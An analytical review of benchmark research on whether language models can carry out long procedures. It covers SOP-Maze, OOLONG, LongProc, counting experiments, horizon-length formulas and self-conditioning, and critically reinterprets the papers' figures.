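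Zheng and colleagues attribute V3.2's pattern to the "structural chaos" of the graph near the second threshold, but their results by chain length suggest a simpler explanation, that V3.2 became more likely to answer no as the chains got longer. It was wrong on 4% of pairs that a single statement links, 58% of pairs two links apart and about 85% of pairs three links apart. The paper describes the last figure as near random, but guessing between yes and no would give an error rate of 50%. The correct answer for all these pairs is yes, so V3.2 must have answered no to most of those three links apart.

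A model that answered yes only when a statement linked the two variables directly would usually be right near the first threshold, because most pairs there are unequal. At the second threshold, about 95% of pairs are equal but not directly linked, and the model would get all of these wrong. As p rises further, direct statements become more common and its errors fall again. This strategy would therefore produce a peak in errors at about the observed place and height. V3.2 did somewhat better than this on chains of two links, so the strategy can't explain all of its results, but most of the pattern requires no multi-step work.

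Removing the rules of equality from the prompt had no visible effect on V3.2 with thinking off, and adding worked examples hardly helped. Describing the task as a search for connected parts of a graph lowered the error rate, perhaps because the training data contain many graph problems. Zheng and colleagues also drew five answers to each question and counted the question as correct if any was right. Random guessing would pass that test 97% of the time, since it fails only if all five guesses are wrong. V3.2 still had a high error rate near the threshold, so it must have repeated the same wrong answer on many questions.

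V3.2 probably wrote few or no steps with thinking off, because the required output was a single word. The fall from above 90% to about 1% therefore shows how much thinking helps compared with answering directly.

Thinking did not eliminate errors. R1 made more errors when it answered ten questions about a graph in one context than when it answered one question per graph. With 200 variables, its error rate exceeded 10% in some cases even with one question per graph.

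### SOP-Maze: procedures from a business

Companies write standard operating procedures for their staff, and increasingly for language models. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) takes 397 tasks in 23 scenarios from the logs of Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. The model might have to handle a restaurant reservation, classify a complaint or compare bulk orders. It receives a procedure averaging about 5,000 tokens, an input (often a conversation with a customer) and a required output format. For free-form replies, the model also gives the number of the matching reply in the procedure, so that a program can grade the answer.

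Wang and colleagues divide the tasks into two types, named after plant roots. Lateral-root tasks are wide and shallow, with at most three levels of decisions but an average of 58 possible end points. A single decision can have more than ten options. Heart-root tasks are deep, with a long chain of conditions that the model has to follow in order.

A correct answer scores 100, a wrong answer in the right format scores 20, and anything else scores 0. A model that always respects the format and is always wrong would therefore average 20. Six models ran both with and without thinking:

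| Model | Wide tasks, off | Wide tasks, on | Deep tasks, off | Deep tasks, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24 | 32 | 50 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 32 | 57 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 | 28 | 57 | 60 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 24 | 31 | 53 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 | 21 | 36 | 42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 24 | 40 | 40 |

Thinking added an average of six points on the wide tasks and five on the deep ones. Wang and colleagues describe the advantage as especially noticeable on the wide tasks, which holds for four of the six pairs, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B gained more on the deep tasks. The gains on the wide tasks are more impressive than they look because the scores start close to 20. If every reply had the right format, a rise from 24 to 32 would mean the share of correct answers went from 5% to 15%. The benefit was among the clearest in comparing bulk orders, where Opus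 4 went from 15 to 48 and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 20 to 52.

Some of the gap comes from formatting rather than from following the procedure. On a task about scheduling promotions, Opus 4 scored 0 with thinking off, which means none of its replies had a valid format. With thinking on, it scored 19, about what a model gets for well-formatted wrong answers. Thinking helped it format its replies, but probably didn't help it find the right dates.

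According to Wang and colleagues, non-reasoning models struggled with the number of branches in the wide tasks. In the deep tasks, they often "hopped", meaning that they correctly identified what the customer wanted but then inserted an unrelated step into the reply. At other times they repeated steps or listed several candidates without choosing one. Reasoning models skipped steps too, and their traces suggest that they often did so because they wrongly judged that the conditions for a later step were already met. They also missed rules of precedence, often following step 3 when both steps 3 and 9 applied and an instruction gave step 9 priority.

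The best model on the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on, solved only 132 of the 397 tasks, partly because Wang and colleagues chose scenarios and inputs that reflected the difficulties staff had with language models. They also corrected contradictions in the procedures but deliberately left gaps in the logic, so the procedures are less fully specified than those in the synthetic tasks.

The inputs can also cause errors. To separate these from errors caused by the procedure, Wang and colleagues simplified three scenarios in stages for the three best models, all with thinking on. In one scenario, the models had to work out from timestamps how long a customer waited for a reply. Accuracy reached 90% when the researchers removed the procedure and asked about the delay directly, so the models could do the calculation but often got it wrong inside a long set of instructions. Removing the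 procedure helped much less in a scenario where customers answered sales pitches with sarcasm. Accuracy levelled off at around 70% because the models still mistook some sarcastic replies for enthusiasm.

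## Can a model split a long text into pieces and process every piece?

Each procedure in SOP-Maze applied to a single case. Everyday requests often apply one short instruction to many items instead. For example, a user might ask the model to label every comment in a file and report how many are complaints. The model has to divide the text, process each piece and combine the results. Each piece is easy to process, but the model can still skip one, mix up the partial results or run out of tokens before it reaches the end.

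### Counting items in groups

Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, tested a very simple version of this procedure. They gave models a list of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple", and asked how many items it contained. In the full version, they divided the list into groups with vertical bars and told the model to count the items in each group, report the counts as "part1", "part2" and so on, and then add them up. Other conditions left out the bars, the written counts or both. When they left out only the bars, they asked for written steps with just "Let's count step by step."

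The groups had 6 to 9 items for the three open-weight models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often each model's total was exactly correct on the longest lists it received.

| Model | List length | No bars, answer only | No bars, steps | Bars, answer only | Bars, steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama3-8B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
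| Gemma3-27B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

On these lists, telling the first four models, all non-reasoning, to count step by step barely helped. Dividing the list into groups with bars, without having the model write down each group's count, often made the answers worse. Hasani and colleagues think this is because the model's internal count restarts at every bar, so a model that answers immediately may report the size of one group instead of the total. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's were exactly the size of the largest group.

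They conclude that both the bars and the written counts are necessary, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved a lot with either one alone. It is a reasoning model, so it may well have counted the groups in its hidden trace even when it replied with only the total. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, was another exception. On lists of 41 to 50 items with bars, it scored 75% without written counts and 52% with them.

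When the full procedure failed, the model had usually miscounted a group rather than added the counts incorrectly. It also counted each group less accurately when the list had more groups. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 95% of lists with 11 to 20 items, which contain about two groups. At the same accuracy per group, it would have been right on about 86% of lists with six groups, but it scored 24% on lists of 41 to 50 items. Part of the difficulty may be finding the right group among several that look alike. When the input labelled each group "part1", "part2" and so on, accuracy on lists of 31 to 40 items was 64%, compared with 38% for the version with bars.

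### What happens inside the model

Hasani and colleagues also traced the counts through Qwen2.5-7B with CountScope, a tool from their group's earlier paper, *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. CountScope copies one token's internal activations into an otherwise blank counting prompt, and the researchers treat the number the model then gives as the count stored at that token. The count rose item by item within a group and restarted after each bar. The last item in a group and the comma or bar next to it held the group's total.

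When the model wrote the count for a group, it attended mostly to that group's last item and comma. When it wrote the final answer, it attended to the counts it had already written and very little to the original list. Attention patterns don't prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers also set the activations at the end of a group to zero, which made the correct count for that group much less likely.

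They also swapped activations between two lists, in layers 18 to 24 at the tokens that carry the second count. For example, if the model had written counts of 7, 4 and 8 for one list and 5, 6 and 3 for the other, the swap would change the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, as expected if the model now added 6 in the first list and 4 in the second. Among the attention heads, which move information between tokens, one in layer 22 mattered most for writing the group counts and another in the same layer mattered most for the total. In this small model, at least, the written procedure therefore corresponds to separate stages of internal computation.

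Researchers disagree about why models miscount long undivided lists. Hasani and colleagues think models run out of layers, because the count builds up from layer to layer and the number of layers is fixed. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) instead attributes the failure to routing, the way information travels through the model to its output. If so, a model could represent the count correctly and still report the wrong number.

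The experimenters placed the bars and chose group sizes they knew the models could handle. The results therefore show that models can process and combine pieces someone else has marked, but not that they can choose suitable pieces themselves.

### Labelling thousands of items

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) leaves the splitting to the model. The synthetic part of the benchmark fills the input with short texts, such as headlines, text messages or film reviews, each with a date and a user ID. The model might have to say which topic is most common, how many messages are spam, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. The prompt doesn't spell out a procedure, but for most questions the only dependable method is to label every item and tally the labels. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model adopts this procedure and whether it can carry it out.

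The labelling is meant to be easy, so Bertsch and colleagues removed any item that two relatively weak models both got wrong. For questions with a numerical answer, a model that is off by one scores 0.75, and each further unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75. The table shows average scores in percent by input length in tokens. A dash marks a length beyond the model's maximum.

| Model | 8,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
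| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 61 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, thinking | 59 | 34 | – |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, instruct | 42 | 21 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 56 | 34 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model tested that scored above 50%. (None of the tested models is among the strongest of autumn 2026.) Among the open-weight models, Olmo's thinking models did much better than its instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions without a long trace. This was also true of a smaller pair with 7 billion parameters. But the thinking version of Qwen3-4B did worse than the instruct version, scoring zero because it almost never gave an answer. It could write up to 256,000 tokens and nearly always used all of them on reasoning.

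### How labelling uses up the token budget

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each headline in the benchmark takes about 90 tokens, including its date and user ID, and the headlines fill about 95% of the input. Suppose that for each headline, a model writes either a 10-token label or a 100-token discussion that repeats the headline and weighs the possible labels.

| Input tokens | Headlines | Tokens for bare labels | Tokens with discussion |
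| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 84 | 840 | 8,400 |
| 64,000 | 676 | 6,760 | 67,600 |
| 128,000 | 1,351 | 13,510 | 135,100 |

A model that discusses every headline writes more tokens than it reads. With 128,000 tokens of input, a single pass exceeds GPT-6 Astra's output limit, which is also 128,000 tokens, and checking the labels a second time would double the output. Shorter items require even more output for the same amount of input. The benchmark's short quiz questions take about 39 tokens each, so more than 3,000 of them fit into the same input, and discussing them all would take over 300,000 tokens. Labels alone would easily fit within the limit, but a model trained to reason at length may not write only labels.

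This can explain failures on long inputs, but not why Qwen3-4B scored zero at 8,000 tokens. At that length, the model had room to discuss every headline about 30 times, so it must have spent most of its tokens on something other than a single careful pass, perhaps on repeatedly checking its labels.

The evidence on R1 is also less clear than it looks. R1 scored below the random baseline on the synthetic part. Bertsch and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to classify 2,400 of R1's traces. By its classification, 56.3% gave no answer, 75.7% broke off mid-sentence, and 26.6% included debate about whether the task was feasible. They suggest that R1 ran out of tokens because it labelled every item before deciding which ones were relevant.

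The paper includes parts of one such trace, in which R1 had to classify just 21 pairs of sentences and stopped partway through the twentieth. R1 uses roughly 100 tokens on each pair shown. If the omitted pairs were similar, the whole trace was only about 2,000 tokens long, which shouldn't exhaust the budget of a model built to write long traces. R1 also scored about as low on short inputs as on long ones, although it should run out of tokens less often when there are fewer items. Something else, such as an unusually low output limit, may have cut these runs short, so the result is weak evidence about what R1 can do.

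Stronger models also ran out of tokens. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its token limit and returned nothing on 64% of the synthetic questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. Gemini 3 Pro's figure fell to 12% when the input was twice as long, and the researchers couldn't explain why. GPT-5.2 usually declined to attempt the task at 256,000 tokens.

More reasoning therefore helps only while there is room for it. Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano at low and high reasoning effort. High effort helped on short inputs, but it made little difference beyond about 64,000 tokens and did slightly worse at 256,000. They suggest that extra effort encourages the model to list a label for every item, which works only if the list fits.

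Token limits are only part of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the correct label next to every item, so the models only had to find the relevant items and count them. The four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains weren't consistently larger on longer inputs. So the models could mostly label the items but had trouble keeping track of which ones mattered and how many there were.

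### Turning a web page into a table

Some tasks require the model to write one line of output for each piece, so the answer shows how far the model has got. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on six such tasks, with detailed instructions for each. In one of them, HTML to TSV, the model receives the code of a web page, such as a list of films, and must write a table row for each film with its title, year, genre and rating. Answers are graded by F1 score, which combines the share of the correct rows that the model found with the share of its own rows that are correct.

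The benchmark has three levels, named after their maximum output of about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Even at the top level, the correct tables averaged only 3,700 tokens, taken from pages of 38,000 tokens. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and the reasoning models among them are versions of Qwen and Llama distilled from R1.

| Model | Kind | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
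| Qwen2.5-32B | Non-reasoning | 75 | 47 | 25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 78 | 54 | 39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Non-reasoning | 78 | 60 | 52 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 75 | 60 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 87 | 76 | 66 |

Every model got worse as the table got longer. Training on R1's traces helped Qwen, especially on the longest tables, but didn't help Llama. One would expect a limited benefit here, because copying rows needs little hidden reasoning.

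The benefit was much larger in a task called Path Traversal. The prompt lists connections between cities, and the model has to write out the route from one city to another. Each city has exactly one onward connection, so the model doesn't have to search among possible routes, but the next connection could be anywhere in the list. At the middle level, Llama-3.3-70B got 1% of routes right and its distilled version got 90%. Qwen got 0% and its distilled version got 61%. These scores exaggerate the contrast with the table task, because a single mistake makes the whole route wrong, while a table with one bad row still earns most of the credit.

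Ye and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's errors on the longest tables. In eight, the model had skipped rows or written only the first few, and in seven it had made up details, such as a street name in an address. The model failed to process every piece even though each piece needed little more than copying. Accuracy also fell when the model had to select rows, for example by listing only the action films. On the longest pages, GPT-4o scored 78 when extracting everything and 53 when filtering.

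A long output is harder for a model to continue even when everything in it so far is correct. Ye and colleagues tested this on Path Traversal and on a task about tracking people's beliefs. They divided the correct output for each task into four parts, and before testing each part, they gave the models all the earlier parts without errors. The models did worse on the later parts, and mistakes in the earlier parts could not be the reason.

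Reasoning models ran out of tokens in LongProc as well, although its limit of 16,000 tokens was much lower than in most current systems. In the longest version of Countdown, a number puzzle for which the prompt specifies a search procedure, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B needed more tokens than the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B and finished only 52% of its runs, compared with 78%. It solved 98% of the runs it finished, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, so its overall success rate of 51% was close to the other model's 55%.

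### Handing the loop to a program

Alternatively, a program can split the text. For the 1,351 headlines above, a short script could send the model 20 at a time, in 68 calls, store the labels and count them at the end. If the model discusses every headline, it still writes about 135,000 tokens in total, but each call involves only about 1,800 tokens of headlines and 2,000 of discussion. The script also tracks which headlines it has sent, so it doesn't skip or repeat a batch. The model can still mislabel a headline or leave one out within a batch, but the script can check that 20 labels came back.

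Someone has to write that script, but Bertsch and colleagues point out that most users paste in a long text and ask their question. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which the model writes the script. The long input is stored outside the model's context, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect the input, split it and call a language model on the parts. The model that writes the code sees only what the code returns.

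The system's benefits could come from two parts, the code and the extra model calls. Code alone was enough to get past the context limit, and coding agents such as Claude Code could do this too. But the extra calls were important on tasks like those in Bertsch and colleagues' benchmark, where almost every line matters. Qwen3-Coder used them to label the text line by line. Without them, it had to use keyword rules, because a program can't judge whether a comment is a complaint. On OOLONG-Pairs, a related test, GPT-5 with several levels of these calls did much better than the coding agents.

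A separate context for each part is useful even without a program. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a fresh context for a subproblem, solve it there and pass only the answer back, much like a function call. In an ordinary reasoning trace, the discussion of the first headline is still in the context when the model reaches the thousandth.

These methods also have drawbacks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the experiments from *Recursive Language Models* with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reported that recursion can lead models to make redundant calls, break the required format and use far more time and tokens.

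### Keeping the tally outside the text

In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) keep only the running result outside the text. Their example is counting how many different users reported an error. A plain tally would count a user with two reports twice, and an exact list of users grows with the data, so they use HyperLogLog, an established algorithm that estimates the number of distinct items from a table of fixed size, here 2,048 numbers.

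The algorithm turns each user ID into a scrambled number, always the same one for the same user. Part of that number selects a place in a table, and the rest gives a rank. High ranks are rare, so they tend to appear only when there are many different users. Each place keeps the highest rank it receives, so a second report from the same user changes nothing. To combine the tables from two pieces of a text, the program takes the larger value at each place. In tests with up to 256 pieces, the result was identical to that of a single pass. The table takes up 2 kilobytes however long the text is, and the typical error is about 2.3%.

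Song and colleagues used the Oolong data to build questions with two possible answers, where the right choice depended, for instance, on whether more than 100 users were affected. On the 94 questions whose full text fitted into the context, when the models read the text themselves, Qwen 3.6 scored at best 57%, little better than guessing, and Gemma 4 scored 80%. When they were given the estimate, they scored 97% and 100%.

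The comparison favors the method because the researchers prepared the records from the dataset's own labels, so no model had to read and label the items. It tests only the last stage of the procedure, combining the results, which is the stage models struggled with when Bertsch and colleagues supplied the labels. Ordinary code is even more accurate at that stage when there is time to run it. On a subset of the questions, both models answered all 1,200 correctly by writing a program, while answers based on the estimates were 91% correct with Qwen and 99% with Gemma. The programs took an average of 1,260 tokens for Qwen and 209 for Gemma, compared with about two tokens for an answer based on an estimate.

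### When the pieces depend on each other

Headlines and apples can be processed in any order, but many texts can't be split into independent pieces. The second part of Bertsch and colleagues' benchmark uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times the players rolled dice. In one passage, a player rolls, learns that a rule was misapplied, takes back the move and rolls again. The two rolls should count as one, but a program that split the transcript between them and counted each half separately would count two.

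The researchers also gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code, with up to five steps to look things up in these transcripts. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the one or two transcripts directly. This system retrieved only selected passages, so a loop over every piece might have done better. But a loop would still need overlapping pieces or some way to pass information from one piece to the next, and the program would then have to carry the same kind of state that the model had trouble tracking.

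## How many steps can a model carry out before it makes a mistake?

When each step builds on the previous result, a single mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. The number of steps a model completes before its first mistake depends mainly on how often it makes mistakes, and a simple formula gives a first estimate of that number.

### A formula for horizon length

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets two steps in a row right with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. This probability falls to a threshold s when p^H = s. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the number of steps, H = ln(s)/ln(p).

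| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains on single steps can be worth a lot. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. (A horizon in steps is different from the time horizons of METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, which measure a task by how long it takes a person.)

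The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate at every step, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and real models can violate all of them.

If mistakes cluster, the formula can be badly wrong in either direction, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose a model misreads the instructions in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that half the runs will have failed by step 69, but 99% would succeed at any length.

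Models also correct some of their mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from failures two to three times as often as instruct models. On another benchmark, LogiQA2, instruct models recovered more often. These benchmarks test problem solving, so the rates may differ when a model carries out a given procedure.

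### A running total, one word at a time

Sinha and colleagues used a running-total task to test whether accuracy stays constant. In this task, the model looks up words in a dictionary and adds their numbers. The researchers can lengthen the procedure by adding turns or by supplying more words per turn. They began with one word per turn and told the models to reply with only the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, using 100 runs.

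All the models except the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. If step accuracy were constant, a horizon of 15 would mean that the model got about 95% of steps right, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect first step. Step accuracy, which doesn't penalise a model for earlier mistakes, did decline as the conversation went on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) replaces the constant error rate with one that grows with depth, although the models in its puzzles also have to work out which steps to take.

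Models that only had to look up a number, or only had to add two numbers, stayed almost perfectly accurate over long conversations. When models received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look the numbers up, so the difficulty seems to be maintaining the total while doing something else.

Larger models carried out more steps before making a mistake, even though the task requires no knowledge that the smaller ones lack. The researchers tested a version of the idea that a larger model works like several smaller ones correcting errors by majority vote. They sampled several answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn and took the majority answer, but this helped only slightly.

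### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy could decline because the conversation gets longer or because mistakes accumulate in it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces their accuracy. Very large non-reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with a correct history. But even the largest models did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest it is a side effect of the way language models learn from examples in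 their context. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation may treat a history full of wrong totals as a pattern to continue.

Self-conditioning is different from carrying an old mistake forward, which Serval (2026) examined in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, worked through a ledger and numbered each record. At about step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's latest reply to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, adding 1 correctly each time. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

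With thinking on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning makes a model focus more on getting the task right and less on continuing whatever is in its context. The other is that traces from earlier turns are usually deleted, which lets the model work on each turn independently. The researchers read some of the traces and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

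The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Gemma3 models told to work step by step still did worse as errors accumulated, so writing out the steps is not enough to prevent the decline. But the Gemma3 models also kept their earlier working in the context, so they differed from the Qwen3 models in more than training. In another test, Gemma3-12B did much better when the researchers kept only the last few turns in its context. Removing old mistakes can therefore help without reinforcement learning, but this supports the second explanation only indirectly, because the thinking models could still see all their wrong answers.

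Telling the models to recheck their previous total at every turn did not solve the problem. Gemma3 improved at first but used up its context window sooner. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Self-conditioning, or something like it, may also occur in practical work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures by AI agents on three benchmarks and estimated that it was involved in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one shopping task, for example, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgment, since it is often debatable whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

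### Many steps in one turn

Sinha and colleagues then supplied all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. No non-reasoning model could handle more than six words when answering directly. Writing out the steps raised this limit considerably, as the serial-computation argument predicts, and models with reasoning training handled the longest lists. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to each result, assuming constant accuracy.

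| Reasoning model | Words at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

To limit costs, the researchers used only 20 to 50 runs for the frontier models. With so few runs, a score of 80% has a standard error of 6 to 9 percentage points, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's lead is much too large for that.

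However, a model doesn't have to take 2,176 sequential steps to add up the values for a list of 2,176 words. Numbers can be added in any order, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the sum belongs to the complexity class TC⁰, so a transformer could in theory compute it in a single pass. The models they tested were nowhere near doing this, but a model trained for the task might learn to. When the words arrive one per turn, the model does have to work in sequence, because it must reply before it sees the next word.

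As a check, the researchers replaced the numbers with 2×2 matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Complexity theorists generally believe that no constant-depth circuit can multiply a long list of them. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two matrices, and written steps again helped a lot. The failure on two matrices isn't good evidence about long sequences, because multiplying just one pair takes eight multiplications and four additions.

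The number of steps a model can carry out also depends on how the task divides them into turns. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer long ones. Gemma3-12B did best with the shortest and longest turns and badly with those in between.

### Following the rules of a state machine

The running-total task requires both lookup and addition. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) removed the addition by asking models to run a finite-state machine. The prompt lists rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk", and the model has to report the new state after each action. The states and actions are unrelated words, so the model can't guess the rules from the words' meanings.

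With four states, five actions and one action per turn, larger Qwen models did better, but even the best, Qwen3-235B, had a task accuracy of only about 50%. The smaller models also became less accurate at individual turns as the conversation went on. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, but they didn't plant any errors, so the length of the conversation could also be responsible.

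They then compared two machines with 80 rules each. On the machine with 40 states and 2 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of 100% after 50 steps. On the machine with 2 states and 40 actions, its task accuracy was only about 50%, which corresponds to a constant step accuracy of 98.6%. Qwen3-235B also did much better with 40 states. Samiei and colleagues think the models have trouble finding the right rule when 40 rules start from the same state. But on the other machine, 40 rules share the same action, so the number of similar rules can't be the whole explanation. Each rule names the state first, which may also matter because it makes the rules for one state look more alike than the rules for one action.

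When each turn contained two actions, accuracy fell sharply for models that answered directly. Turning reasoning on restored much of it, because the model could then write down the state after the first action.

### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts from two numbers, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, as in S5 = S4 / S2. The prompt contains the whole procedure and an instruction to show every step. The main score is first-answer accuracy, which counts only the first answer in the required tags and checks it to three decimal places. The average score across 15 models fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

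A constant accuracy per step can't explain both the 63% score at 5 steps and the 20% score at 95 steps. The first implies 91% accuracy per step, and at that rate almost no run would get through 95 steps. The second implies 98%. The average probably combines runs that fail almost immediately, because the model is weak or the procedure is hard, with runs by stronger models or on easier procedures that last much longer.

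Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on procedures that used only addition or only subtraction than on those that used only multiplication or only division. Repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10¹⁹⁰, so later steps in those procedures could be much harder than the first ones. Accuracy also fell as procedures got longer when the inputs were between 0 and 1, so the size of the values wasn't the only factor.

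Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use any of the last seven values instead of only the most recent. Even a model that has written out all its steps has to find the right value among many similar lines.

In many of the failures on long procedures, the model gave no readable answer. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of replies with a readable answer fell by 25 percentage points, so missing answers could account for more than half of the 43-point drop in accuracy. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share fell by 61 points. A tight output limit is unlikely to be the main cause of the missing answers, because when a model reached the initial limit of 32,768 tokens without a correct answer, Panda and colleagues reran the problem with the model's full context window.

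The models rarely corrected an answer once they had given it. Counting a problem as solved if any tagged answer was right raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points. This measure doesn't count mistakes that a model noticed before giving its first answer, so the models may have corrected themselves more often than it shows.

The averages are of little use for comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models, because 12 of the 15 models have 30 billion parameters or fewer and almost all are reasoning models or have a thinking mode. The only clear non-reasoning model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The table shows its accuracy and that of four other models across all the problems.

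| Model | Kind | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Non-reasoning | 1.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Reasoning | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Thinking on or off | 56.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning | 60.0% |

The reasoning model scores half a point higher than the non-reasoning model when Mistral is compared with Olmo, and 37 points higher when Mistral is compared with Qwen3-4B. Neither pair shares a base model, so neither difference isolates the effect of reasoning training.

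### Why the step counts differ so much

The horizons in these studies range from fewer than 15 steps to more than 2,000, partly because the studies count different things as a step. In Serval's ledger task, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes numbering the records over 8,000 steps (20 runs of 400), while the larger Qwen3-32B lost track of its running total within 15 steps. To number a record, the model only has to add 1 to the number in its previous reply. Serval calls this trivial and draws no conclusion from the stable numbering alone.

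The model did not stay as accurate at another part of the same task, recognising records it had already seen. Its error rate was about six times as high after step 200 as before it, partly because some repeats came from much further back and partly because the model began to report new records as old ones. The numbering also went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. A single model can therefore have very different horizons for different parts of one procedure.

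Arithmetic also affects the results. Gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy in the tests by Panda and colleagues, but its accuracy fell by more than 55 points between 5 and 95 steps. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, gave the same model a longer procedure and let software tools do the arithmetic. The procedure, MD5, is a standard function that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. Computing it took 196 tool calls, and the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next.

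On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of them (62%) got it right. The formula predicts 14% for a model with 99% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs ended without a fingerprint, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted a development run. Counting all of these as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. Panda and colleagues count a missing answer as a failure, while Pai and Xian leave it out of their main figure, so the two scores for gpt-oss-120b are not directly comparable.

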